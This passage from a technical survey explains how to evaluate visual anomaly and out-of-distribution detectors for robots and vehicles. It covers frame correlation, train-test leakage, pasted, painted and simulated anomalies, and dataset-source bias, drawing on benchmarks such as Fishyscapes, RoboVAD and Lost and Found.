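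The imbalance is worse in the 324,408-frame version. Its test set has 84,576 anomalous frames, of which 13,358 show people and only 93 show water, about three seconds of video. If a detector switched from ranking all the water frames above every normal frame to ranking them all below, its overall AUROC would fall by only about 0.001. An evaluator who cares about puddles therefore has to report them separately, using very little data.

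Frame-level scores can also understate a detector's performance. Despite the AUROC of 0.48 for tape, a drone running the whole-frame detector raised the alarm at a tape during a demonstration flight, because only some of the frames on the approach had to cross the threshold. With the later detector, a drone stopped and backtracked at a tape that its ordinary obstacle detection would have missed. These single demonstrations do not give a detection rate, but they suggest scoring each *encounter*, one continuous meeting between the robot and one unusual thing, as well as each frame.

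### Showing the detector a few real anomalies

A robot's makers usually have a few recordings of things that went wrong and may want to train on them. Mantegazza and colleagues used the 132,838-frame corridor set to test how much this helps. Their detector uses an autoencoder to reduce each frame to 128 numbers. A second network, Real-NVP, then learns how probable those numbers are among normal frames. The OOD score is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable frames score high.

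To use known anomalies, they paired each with a normal frame during training and added the penalty

max(0, γ + *L*(normal) − *L*(anomalous)),

where *L* is the OOD score and γ was set to 100. The penalty disappears once the anomalous frame scores at least 100 higher than the normal one.

Without any anomalies in training, the detector had an AUROC of 0.73. With all 18,201 available anomalous frames it reached 0.80, and most of that improvement had come by about 1,000 frames. Just 64 frames gave 0.75. An ordinary classifier, trained to tell normal from anomalous frames, reached only 0.73 with the full set, and with fewer than 64 anomalous frames it did worse than the detector that had seen none. (A 2024 thesis by Mantegazza, *Hazard Detection for Robotic Applications as Visual Anomaly Detection*, puts the gain at 9.6%, which is the rise from 0.73 to 0.80 in relative terms.)

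The result for 64 frames is encouraging, but it may not hold when all the frames come from one recording. The researchers drew their frames at random from the whole training collection, so the sample probably included many recordings. A company with one two-second clip of a spill also has about 60 frames, but they all show the same spill.

When the researchers trained the detector on only some anomaly types, detection improved most for those types. Detection of unseen types improved slightly, and only when training included more than six other types. Training on anomalies did not worsen detection of unseen types, so there is little reason to avoid it. But as with public images, test outliers that resemble the training outliers inflate the score, so evaluators should report results for seen and unseen types separately.

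### Keeping the test apart from the training

Cameras on these robots record 30 frames a second, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. If someone shuffled the frames and set a fifth aside for testing, nearly every test frame would have a near-copy in the training set. The detector could then do well by memorizing the recording. The Lugano researchers avoid this by assigning whole videos to either training or testing.

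Splitting by video still lets the same corridor or box appear in both the training and test sets. *Lost and Found*, a dataset of road debris by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), is split by place. They put objects such as pallets and balls on streets around Stuttgart and drove towards them with a pair of cameras. They recorded 112 sequences in 13 street settings and labeled every tenth frame, 2,104 in all. They used eight of the settings for training and the other five for testing. The images have the same resolution as Cityscapes, whose classes driving researchers often use to define what is normal.

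The objects are less well separated, because 26 of the 35 in the test set also appear in the training set, a limitation that Basart (2021) points out in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*. How much this matters depends on the method. Pinggera and colleagues' detector detects surfaces that stand up from the road and does not learn what objects look like, so having the same pallet in the training set gives it no advantage. A network trained on the labeled obstacles could benefit a good deal. All 35 objects would be new to a network trained only on Cityscapes, except for the bicycles and children, which are Cityscapes classes and which the relabeled version in Fishyscapes leaves out.

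*RoboVAD*, which Dura, Balmuş and Ionescu (2026) released in September, also separates mistakes by type and by task. It contains 1,078 episodes of a robot arm at a table moving one or several cubes, stacking them, pouring rice or putting rings on a peg. A person controls the arm by moving a second arm that it copies, and two fixed cameras record the result. The operator made some of the 1,570 mistakes by accident and others on purpose. The five types are failed grasps, collisions, dropped objects, bad placements and failures to release an object.

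Deciding exactly when a mistake begins is partly a matter of opinion, so two of the creators independently labeled the same 50 episodes. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 1.00 for whether an episode contained a mistake, 0.79 for labeling individual frames, and 0.71 for the type of mistake. Because the people who wrote the definitions disagreed on some frames, a detector can't be expected to match the frame labels perfectly.

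All of an episode's frames, from both cameras, stay on the same side of the split. Rice pouring and ring insertion appear only in the test set, as do collisions and bad placements. This gives four test conditions. The table shows the AUROC over all pooled frames for three of the nine detectors that Dura and colleagues tried.

| Detector | Known tasks, known mistakes | Known tasks, new mistakes | New tasks, known mistakes | New tasks, new mistakes |
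|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowJigsaw-Supervised, trained on labeled mistakes | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| UR-DMU, told only which videos contain mistakes | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| FlowJigsaw-SSL, trained on normal episodes only | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

An evaluator who tested only the first condition would choose the supervised detector, which scores 0.95 there. Its score falls to 0.69 on collisions and bad placements, which are new kinds of mistake for it. The detector trained on no mistakes scores higher on these than on the other mistakes (0.80 against 0.74), so most of the supervised detector's drop probably comes from having learned what particular mistakes look like, rather than from the new ones being harder to see.

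RoboVAD also shows why it helps to keep a recording's frames in order. Both FlowJigsaw detectors receive optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. When Dura and colleagues gave the supervised version ordinary color frames instead, its AUROC in the easiest condition fell from 0.95 to 0.50, no better than guessing. In a single color frame, a cube that has just slipped from the gripper may look like any other cube on the table.

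### Normal images also have to vary

If all the effort goes into the hazards and the normal half of the test comes from leftover footage, the detector will look better than it is. In real use, the corridor robot will meet a repainted wall, winter light and a new sofa, none of which should set off an alarm. If the normal test frames come from the same two weeks as the training frames, the test will include none of these changes.

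Suppose the robot's detector has an AUROC of 0.95 when the evaluator compares hazards with normal frames from those two weeks, but only 0.55 when the normal frames come from three months later. AUROC averages over the normal frames, so a test with half of each would give

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75.

The detector has not changed. The first test merely left out the harmless images that it confuses with hazards.

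The Lugano group recorded its corridors in several phases at different times, varying the lighting and the direction of travel. *Multi-Domain Indoor Dataset for Visual Place Recognition and Anomaly Detection*, by Wozniak, Krzeszowski and Kwolek (2025), has more variety of this kind. Its 89,550 images of nine rooms come from several cameras, some handheld and some mounted on robots (including a humanoid), under different lighting and with people coming and going. In their experiments, only a room the detector has never seen counts as an anomaly, so a person walking through a known room is normal. In the Lugano corridors, a person walking through is an anomaly.

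The robot also produces harmless variation. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 3,700 normal frames from a camera on a robot arm's wrist as the arm reached for a door handle. They then tested it on 371 normal frames and 96 anomalous ones, such as frames where a hand or an object blocked the view. It caught 82% of the anomalous frames, and 74% of its alarms were correct, which implies about 28 false alarms, or one for every 13 normal frames. In later trials, false alarms occurred especially on frames blurred by the arm's own motion. A test set of sharp, carefully chosen normal images would not have revealed this problem.

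Road datasets have a similar gap. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 datasets. One of them, Street Obstacle Sequences, shows real objects on real roads, always by day and in clear weather. It contains no other vehicles or pedestrians, so a detector that raised a false alarm at every van could still get an excellent score on it.

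Recording normal and anomalous footage separately can bias a test set. In *Hazards&Robots*, every video is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous, which makes labeling quick. But if more of the hazard videos happened to come from dim afternoons, a detector that reacted to dimness would appear to detect hazards. The researchers recorded each video's lighting, location and direction so they could check for such patterns. A simpler safeguard is to drive the same route twice within a few minutes, once with the anomalous object and once without it.

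Most of RoboVAD's faulty episodes already allow this comparison, since the arm works normally before and after a mistake. Dura and colleagues calculate the AUROC within each episode and then average the results. On known tasks with new mistakes, UR-DMU gets 0.71 this way, compared with 0.61 when the episodes are pooled. The difference suggests that UR-DMU's errors come partly from scoring whole episodes too high or too low. Those errors would still matter on a working robot, which has to use one threshold for all episodes.

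### Hazards that somebody thought of

The Lugano team staged most of its anomalies, but some happened by chance, such as people walking by unexpectedly and objects left in the wrong place. The two kinds support different conclusions. Staging lets the evaluator record a puddle twenty times in different light, which is needed to estimate how often the detector misses puddles. Staged recordings provide no information about how often puddles occur, or about hazards that nobody thought to stage.

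The Lugano list is fairly imaginative, with sawdust, foam and objects attached to the robot itself, but the few researchers who drew it up used things they could carry into a university corridor and clean up afterwards. Real smoke, a collapsed ceiling or a person having a seizure would be harder to arrange. Bogdoll and colleagues make the same point about roads, where someone has to choose and place the objects by hand and nobody can film the situations that would be truly dangerous.

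Staff also influence how the robot encounters a hazard. In the short Lugano videos, the object is in view from the start and the robot drives towards it. In an office, the robot may come around a corner and find a cable half hidden behind a bin. Anyone staging hazards could ask a colleague who does not know the detector to choose the positions, including some awkward ones.

Chance encounters are too few to give reliable detection rates, but they can reveal categories missing from the staged test. Suppose the corridor robot meets ten surprises during a trial, and four of them belong to no staged category. The staged test then covers roughly 60% of the surprises this building produces, though ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. This check requires labels that distinguish staged encounters from chance ones.

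Even a perfect list would cover only one place. Six corridors on one campus share an architect, a cleaning schedule and much of their furniture. RoboVAD comes from one model of arm in a tabletop setting, a limitation that Dura and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator needs several sites to measure how much scores vary between them. The evaluator can train on all but one site, test on the one left out and repeat this for each site. If the scores range from 0.60 to 0.90, the average is a poor guide to the score in a new building.

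### Counting encounters instead of frames

The corridor test set has 9,515 anomalous frames but fewer independent tests. A robot that spends eight seconds approaching a puddle records 240 frames of it, and a detector that misses the puddle in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for data that come in clusters. If there are *n* frames in total, *m* in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames from the same encounter, the data carry about as much information as

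*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent frames. When ρ is 0, every frame counts in full. When ρ is 1, the detector catches either all of an encounter's frames or none, and each encounter counts once.

For illustration, if the 9,515 frames came from 40 encounters of equal length and ρ were 0.8, each encounter would have about 238 frames, and the divisor would be 1 + 237 × 0.8, or about 190. The effective sample size would then be 9,515 / 190, or about 50.

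If the detector catches 80% of the frames, treating the frames as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, while using an effective sample of 50 gives about 11 points. Two detectors that catch 78% and 84% of the frames would look clearly different under the first calculation but could easily be equally good under the second.

Recording 40 more encounters would raise the effective size to 100, but doubling the camera's frame rate would leave it at 50, because *n* and *m* would both double. If ρ were 0.3, the original 40 encounters would be equivalent to about 132 independent frames. Evaluators can estimate ρ from their own results, since they know which frames the detector caught in each encounter.

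Wozniak and colleagues' results are some evidence that errors in neighboring images are strongly correlated in practice. Their method classified single images as known or unknown rooms with 80% accuracy. Taking the median score over a sequence of images gave an accuracy of between 81% and 84%. If errors in neighboring images were independent, a majority vote among three images would be right about 90% of the time. The method apparently tends to get whole stretches of a sequence wrong.

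The road datasets are also smaller when counted by video or sequence instead of by frame. Street Obstacle Sequences has 1,129 labeled frames from 20 videos, and Bogdoll and colleagues call it highly redundant. The *Lost and Found* test set has 1,068 frames from 61 sequences. RoboVAD has more separate examples, with 1,570 mistakes that last about 22 frames each on average.

Safety engineers often care most about the case in which the detector misses nothing. Suppose the corridor robot raises the alarm in all 60 independent encounters with a hazard. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. That chance is still 5% when *p* is 4.9%, so the test cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that the robot misses about one hazard in twenty. The rule of three approximates the upper limit on the miss rate as 3/*n* for *n* encounters without a miss. Lowering the limit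 to 1% would take about 300 such encounters. A single miss among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%.

The rule applies only to the kind of encounter tested. Sixty encounters with staged puddles in one corridor support a claim only about staged puddles in that corridor, and if all 60 use the same puddle under the same lamp, they are hardly independent. Testing ten kinds of hazard this way takes 600 encounters, which is feasible for a group that has already made 550 sorties.

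Hazards that nobody can stage can take many years to collect. If floods occur on one patrol in a thousand, as in the earlier example, the corridor robot would need about 60,000 patrols to encounter 60 of them, which would take more than sixteen years at ten patrols a night.

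## What does editing the robot's own images add?

The corridor robot may patrol for months without encountering a flood, but an evaluator can add one to a recorded frame in minutes. Editing changes one thing and keeps the robot's camera, viewpoint and building the same. The evaluator can then run the perception model on both the original and the edited frame. If the model detects a chair in the original but misses it once water covers the floor, the edit must have caused the miss. Web photographs don't allow this comparison, and staged recordings allow it only roughly because light and position shift between drives.

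However, a single edited frame captures only one moment of a robot's approach to a hazard. To imitate an eight-second approach, the evaluator would have to place the same puddle in 240 consecutive frames, with the right size and perspective in each. Most published sets consist of separate edited images, so evaluators can't use them to test whether a robot would notice a hazard in time to stop.

### Noise, blur and fog

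The simplest edits are digital corruptions. A program adds noise to the whole frame, blurs it or changes its brightness, usually at several levels of severity. The right answers stay the same, so this is covariate shift and the old labels still apply. The best-known collection, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five severities each. Its usual score, the corruption error, adds up a model's error rates *E* over the five severities *s* of a corruption *c* and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

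CE*_c* = Σ*_s* E*_s,c*(model) / Σ*_s* E*_s,c*(AlexNet).

A value above 100% means that the model did worse than AlexNet. A plot of accuracy against severity is more useful to a robot's makers than this ratio, because it shows the severity level at which the model begins to fail. But the severity levels have no physical units. "Motion blur, level 3" doesn't correspond to any particular driving speed, so the makers can't turn the plot into a speed limit.

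Fog is easier to tie to physical conditions. In the standard formula, a pixel's new color is

*J t* + *A*(1 − *t*), with *t* = e^(−β*d*),

where *J* is the clear color, *A* the color of the fog, *d* the distance to whatever the pixel shows, and β the density of the fog. Visibility is about 3/β. If smoke cuts visibility in the corridor to 10 meters, β is 0.3. A door 5 meters away then keeps 22% of its contrast, while a chair 1 meter away keeps 74%. A plain grey overlay would fade both equally. The formula needs a distance for every pixel, and it assumes even fog and even light. Real smoke drifts in patches, and a robot with its own lamp lights up the smoke directly in front of it.

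### Photographing the same pictures again

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera to find out how well digital corruptions represent physical changes. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room, switched two ceiling lamps on or off, and varied the camera's light sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. In each light, they photographed half of the pictures with 64 combinations of manual settings and the other half with 27, and took five more shots of every picture with automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. It tests general image classifiers rather than robots, but light and camera settings affect robots too.

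The researchers then fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier in several ways. The table shows its accuracy on digitally corrupted pictures and on the new photographs.

| Images used for fine-tuning | ImageNet-C (digital) | ImageNet-ES (photographed) |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, only cropped, resized or flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Strong digital alterations added | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Photographs from the studio added | 51.8% | 55.8% |
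| Both added | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training with strong digital alterations raised accuracy on digital corruptions by 6.4 points but did not improve accuracy on the photographs, where the half-point drop is too small to mean much. Training on photographs improved accuracy on other photographs but hardly at all on digital corruptions. If the corridor robot's makers trained on digital noise and blur and then tested on ImageNet-C's corruptions, they would see an improvement that might disappear when the corridor lights were dimmed.

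Another of Baek and colleagues' results suggests that the digital alterations help. A ResNet-50 trained with the same alterations and pretrained on a larger image collection scored 61.4% across the manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The larger collection may explain the difference, since the fine-tuning experiment changed only the alterations and showed no benefit.

The ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure, which many robots' cameras use. With the best manual camera settings, it recognized 80.1%. Some settings that worked well for the classifier produced washed-out images that people found hard to read, so an evaluator cannot judge by eye how much a change will reduce accuracy.

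The studio is partly artificial too, as Baek and colleagues acknowledge. A screen is flat and gives off light, whereas a real chair reflects light and casts a shadow. The screen alone probably does little harm, since the best setting came within about six points of the originals. The corridor robot's makers can avoid the problem by dimming the real lamps and changing the exposure on the real camera, which takes little more effort than adding digital noise.

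### Pasting in an object

An edit can change the content of a frame by adding an object, and the oldest way to do this is to paste in an object cut from another photograph. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* does this with street scenes from Cityscapes to test segmentation networks, which label every pixel.

Fishyscapes takes the objects in its Static set from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had already outlined each object. It uses only classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cow, sofa, boat and bottle, and leaves out objects that are very small or cut off by the edge of the photograph. A program gives each remaining object a random size and position, with mammals more likely in the lower half of the image and birds and airplanes in the upper half. It then adjusts the object to look more like part of a Cityscapes image. The labels come directly from the pixels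 the program replaced, so no further labeling by hand is needed.

Because the objects are placed almost at random, a detector can't do well just by flagging certain parts of the image, but some placements are unrealistic, such as a sofa in front of an upper-floor window. Anyone can download the original Cityscapes images and subtract them to reveal the pasted object, so the benchmark adds synthetic fog to the backgrounds of some images to guard against this kind of cheating. Static has 30 public images for tuning and 1,000 hidden ones.

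Researchers can overfit their detectors to a fixed set of objects, so the benchmark also has a Web set, which its creators planned to renew every three months. A script searches the internet for recently uploaded pictures with transparent backgrounds, and a person removes unsuitable ones. Research groups submit a working program instead of a list of answers, so the benchmark can test a detector on pictures uploaded after the detector was finished.

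By June 2019 the process for blending a web object into a street scene had these steps:

1. Soften the outline so that the object fades into the background over a few pixels.
2. Move its brightness towards that of the pixels it covers.
3. Shift its colors towards those of the Cityscapes image.
4. Add the blur that a moving car's camera would produce, and further blur for depth.
5. Add color noise, and a glow that imitates overexposure.

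Fishyscapes includes unedited images from *Lost and Found*, the road-debris dataset from Stuttgart, to check that detectors respond to anomalies and not to traces of editing. The original labels cover only the objects and a rough outline of the road, so Fishyscapes labeled the rest of each image, leaving out anything that was neither debris nor a Cityscapes class. It kept 100 images for tuning and 275 for testing, with the two sets taken in different places.

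The real images in Lost and Found are harder than those in Static for reasons besides the lack of editing. The debris covers only about 0.3% of the pixels, against 2.5% for the pasted objects in Static, and that alone lowers average precision (AP). The streets also look different, with many parking lots and industrial areas. A large drop in score from Static to Lost and Found could therefore mean that a detector relies on editing traces, but it doesn't prove it.

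### Wrong light and hard edges

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) argue that pasting makes the task too easy. A pasted cow may be lit from the left in a street lit from the right, stand at an angle that doesn't match the road, or have too sharp an outline. Software that detects doctored photographs uses such clues, and an OOD detector could learn to use them too, although a photograph of a real cow in the street wouldn't contain them.

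The Web set provides some evidence for this. Between March and June 2019, the Fishyscapes team changed the color matching and added motion blur, depth blur and glow. The best detector in March used the same kind of density network as the Lugano group's corridor work to find improbable patterns in a segmentation network's internal features. After the changes, its AP fell from 79% to 42%, and its false positive rate at 95% detection rose from 9% to 47%.

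The density detector's score probably dropped because the detector had been reacting to the way the March objects looked after pasting. The June objects were also different and might have been harder to detect, but they were not harder for every method. A detector based on the network's highest class probability stayed at 18%, and one trained on Cityscapes pixels that fit no class rose from 53% to 57%.

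Hendrycks and colleagues solved this by building the whole scene in a driving simulator. Their StreetHazards dataset contains 250 three-dimensional models, including moose, bathtubs and pirate ships, and the simulator lights each one together with the rest of the street. The 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns, the 1,031 tuning images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images, which contain the anomalies, from two more.

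Simulation fixes the lighting but doesn't use the robot's own images, and the segmentation network must also be trained on simulated streets. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the sizes and positions of the objects can still be unrealistic. Bogdoll and colleagues add that the simulated towns vary only slightly and share a theme.

A companion set, BDD-Anomaly, uses real objects in their natural places instead of artificial ones. Hendrycks and colleagues moved every BDD100K driving image with a motorcycle, bicycle or train from the training data to the test set, so that those objects would be unknown to the network. This left 6,280 images for training, 910 for tuning and 810 for testing. BDD100K has only 180 labeled trains but over 14,000 motorcycles and bicycles, so almost all the unknown objects in the test are two-wheelers. As with the nuisance images in OOD-CV-v2, the results apply to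 a retrained network, not to the one already in the vehicle.

### Painting the object in

Image generators can add objects to the robot's own scene with plausible lighting. In inpainting, a diffusion model fills a marked region of a photograph to match a written description and the surrounding pixels. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) automates this. A segmentation model that accepts text finds "the road", and the program picks a random region on it. Stable Diffusion, an older image generator, then paints an object there from a prompt such as "a good photo of a cat". The segmentation model then outlines the cat in that region, and the program discards the image if the model finds no cat.

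The generator also alters things around the cat, such as lane markings. To limit the damage, the program blends the original image *x* with the painted one *x̃*:

(1 − *m*) *x* + *m* *x̃*,

where *m* is the cat's outline, filled in and blurred at the edge. Inside the outline *m* is close to 1 and the painted pixels remain, while far from it *m* is 0 and the road is untouched. The blurred edge keeps some of the cat's shadow.

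When people compared pairs of images, they preferred the ones with objects placed on the road 43% of the time and the ones with random placement 18% of the time, and otherwise had no clear preference. Running the finished image through the generator again produced a result people preferred only 4% of the time, and made the image clearly less realistic in 25% of cases.

Painting lets an evaluator add the same list of objects to very different backgrounds. De Jorge and colleagues painted 25 kinds of object, such as wild animals and garbage bags, into street images from Cityscapes, IDD (an Indian dataset) and ACDC (recorded in bad conditions such as night). All the detectors were trained on Cityscapes. RPL, a detector that used pasted objects as training outliers, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 88% on the Cityscapes version, 79% on IDD and 65% on ACDC.

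The researchers attribute the decline to the backgrounds. The painted objects got high anomaly scores in all three sets, but ordinary pixels also scored higher in the less familiar scenes, so false alarms increased. The objects differed slightly between sets because the generator darkens a cat at night, but that would be hard to avoid in any realistic test. For the corridor robot, the same experiment could show whether a detector that finds ladders by day fails at night because it misses the ladder or because it gives the dark walls high anomaly scores.

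Generated objects also cause labeling errors that pasted ones don't. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tried to replace known objects in street scenes with unusual ones using Stable Diffusion. Sometimes the model added no object, and sometimes it replaced a car with another car. They checked each result with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects by name, and restored the original image when it found the same kind of object again. This left 11% fewer unusual objects than attempted replacements.

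Ilyas and colleagues made these images for training, but the same mistake would contaminate a test set, just as a public OOD image that shows a known class does. Automatic checking also discards any object that the checking model fails to recognize, so the test loses some of the oddest and least visible objects, which are often the ones an evaluator most wants to include.

### When training and test share the editing

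Many detectors now learn from edited images as well. Researchers usually cut objects out of COCO photographs, paste them into Cityscapes scenes, and train the detector to mark them. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) uses this method and then tests on several datasets, including Fishyscapes Static, which also consists of everyday objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes. The individual objects are new to the detector, but the backgrounds look familiar and the outlines may show traces of cutting similar to those in the training images.

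In some benchmarks the match is closer. Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, pasted objects from LVIS into both the training and test images of Cityscapes and BDD100K. For realism, they scaled each object to suit its distance from the car, and they used different objects for training and testing. But they made both sets with the same process, so a detector can learn in training any trace that the process leaves in the test images.

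Experiments by De Jorge and colleagues partly show how much this inflates scores. The team trained the same detectors without outliers, with pasted COCO objects, and with painted objects from the same COCO classes. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for two detectors on Static and on Fishyscapes' real Lost and Found images.

| Detector | Outliers in training | Static (pasted) | Lost and Found (real) |
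|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | None | 13.9% | 1.6% |
| RPL | Pasted | 89.6% | 58.4% |
| RPL | Painted | 95.1% | 69.2% |
| RbA | None | 59.2% | 61.0% |
| RbA | Pasted | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| RbA | Painted | 77.6% | 78.9% |

Training on pasted objects improved both detectors on real debris, so they must have learned something about unfamiliar objects and not only about pasting. Both improved more on pasted test objects. RPL gained 76 points on those and 57 on the debris, while RbA gained 13 and 10. The gap may exist partly because the training and test objects were both pasted in, and partly because of the size of the debris.

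More surprisingly, detectors trained on painted objects did better on Static than those trained on pasted objects. We would expect the opposite if Static mainly rewarded detectors for recognizing the marks of pasting, so that suspicion looks unfounded for these two detectors. De Jorge and colleagues' process also softens outlines, however, so both methods may still leave some trace in common. Painted objects are not always better for training. On the web photographs in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*'s anomaly set, switching from pasted to painted objects lowered RPL's score from 78% to 68%.

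Hölle and colleagues also suspect that synthetic outliers mislead detectors. Their method trains the detector to assign less evidence to its prediction when an image feature is unlike the training data. This raised AP by 2.5 points on Static, but by 7 on real *Lost and Found* obstacles, which differ more from the pasted COCO objects. The larger gain on *Lost and Found* is consistent with ordinary training having made the detector overconfident in what it learned from pasted objects.

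To check whether a detector is reacting to traces of editing, an evaluator can add known objects to images in the same way as unknown ones. De Jorge and colleagues painted extra cars and people into their test sets for this reason, and penalized detectors that flagged them. The corridor robot's makers could cut a chair out of one frame and paste it into another. Suppose their detector flags 90% of pasted ladders, 70% of pasted chairs, and only 5% of chairs that were already there. Most of its success with ladders would then seem to come from the pasting. If it instead flags only 6% of pasted chairs, the makers can trust the ladder result much more.

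The cleanest arrangement is to train on edited images and test on real ones, as Ilyas and colleagues do. Training with painted outliers raised their object detector's AP on real road obstacles from 12% to 49%. ChatGPT had suggested the 90 kinds of object to paint, and 20 of these also occurred in the test sets. Removing those 20 from training lowered the score by at most 1.5 points on each of three test sets. A second detector lost 3.6 points on *Lost and Found* without those 20, but it lost 4.1 without 20 other kinds that were not in the test sets. Having many kinds of outlier apparently mattered more than having kinds that matched the test objects.

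### How far scores have come

The 2019 Fishyscapes paper concluded that anomaly detection was "far from solved even for ordinary situations". The best average precision was 62% on Static and 34% on the real Lost and Found images, and no method ranked near the top on both.

Scores for individual pixels are now far higher. Hölle and colleagues list a detector called UNO with an AP of 98.0% and a false positive rate of 0.04% on Static, and their own detector with 95.4% and 0.49%. They describe these as results on the validation set, which has only 30 images, so the comparison with 2019 is not exact. But detectors have also improved on real photographs. RbA has an AP of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.08% on *SegmentMeIfYouCan*'s obstacle images, and it reached an AP of 79% on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found images in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments.

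Even these false positive rates matter for a vehicle. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels, so 0.04% is roughly 800 pixels, which would form a square about 29 pixels on a side if they were clustered. At 0.49%, the square would be about 100 pixels on a side, large enough to look like an obstacle.

There has been much less progress on systems that have to draw a box around each unknown object. In 2026 Ilyas and colleagues raised the best AP on the Fishyscapes part of a box-based benchmark from 23% to 39%, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how well the boxes must fit. With the most lenient requirement it was 56%, so loose boxes explain only part of the shortfall. On *Lost and Found*, one version of their system found 65% of the objects and drew about two false boxes for every correct one, so a car that braked for every box would usually brake unnecessarily.

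## What besides novelty can make a public image stand out?

Suppose an evaluator tests the corridor robot's OOD detector on 500 downloaded photographs of dogs and ladders, with 500 of the robot's own frames as the normal images, and gets an AUROC of 0.98. The detector may have responded to the dogs and ladders, but the photographs differ from the frames in other ways too. The camera on the Lugano robot was 22.5 cm above the floor, while people usually take pictures from about eye level and center the subject. Their lenses are also different, and websites shrink and compress uploaded images. A detector that responded only to the compression could score just as well.

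*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* points out that if the normal images come from dataset A and the unusual ones from dataset B, a high benchmark score could come from a detector that separates A from everything else or from one that separates A only from B. The Fishyscapes team was mainly worried about researchers training on B, so it kept most of its test images hidden. Hiding images doesn't protect the corridor robot's evaluator, because a detector that has never processed a web photograph can still give one a high anomaly score due to the photograph's lens or compression.

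### Naming the dataset

In 2011, the computer vision researchers Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 widely used datasets an image came from. The classifier did far better than chance at this task, which they called "Name That Dataset".

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with neural networks and three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, a network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers with machine learning experience averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labeled examples. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. As a check, Liu and He randomly divided one collection into three fake datasets. Accuracy on new images fell to about 33%, so the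 networks had been using real differences between the collections.

Liu and He deliberately made the task hard by avoiding collections limited to one kind of scene. A patrol robot's recordings come from one camera in one building, so they should be even easier to tell apart from web photographs. However, neither this study nor its main follow-up used robot footage.

Researchers disagree about which cues the networks used. Liu and He altered the colors, added noise, blurred the images or reduced their resolution, and accuracy stayed between 68% and 81%. They concluded that the networks were using more than low-level traces such as compression. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that these alterations missed an important trace, the original size of the image. Each collection has its own typical sizes, and resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels leaves slightly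 different marks on small and large originals.

To test this, they trained three networks on real images from the collections and then gave them computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned 75–83% of the textures made at 100 × 100 pixels to DataComp and about half of those made at 640 × 640 to CC, the collections where those sizes are common. In another test, the researchers shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

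The textures are good evidence that image size matters, but the evidence that content hardly matters is weaker. After the double resizing, the networks were still right about twice as often as chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the sources only 47% of the time. But this kind of sorting finds the largest differences among images, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss small but consistent differences between collections. Even so, among the correctly grouped images, those from CC mostly showed people and indoor scenes, those from DataComp products and logos, and those from YFCC the outdoors.

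Either explanation is a problem for the corridor robot's evaluator, but traces of image size are easier to deal with. The evaluator can shrink the photographs and the robot's frames to the same small size and save both with the same compression. The double-resizing result suggests that this will help but leave many cues.

### Do OOD detectors respond to the source?

A network trained to identify which dataset an image came from will use any difference between the datasets that helps. OOD detectors have a different purpose, so we need separate evidence that an image's source affects their scores.

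*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested a score calculated only from simple statistics in the early layers of an image classification network. These statistics reflect an image's appearance more than the objects in it. On a classic benchmark that includes the handwritten digits of MNIST, the score was nearly perfect and beat all the earlier methods in the comparison. A detector could therefore do very well on that benchmark without any information about what the images showed.

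Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built a test set in which an image's source is a much weaker clue to whether its class is new. They took 31,807 images in 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from, and removed known classes by hand. They compared these images with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in unusual styles. When the two sets were about equally far from ImageNet-1K, as measured by a separate network, recent detectors reacted more strongly to familiar objects in unusual styles than to new objects. Across nine detectors and 13 networks, the recent methods were barely better at finding new classes than a detector that uses the highest class probability.

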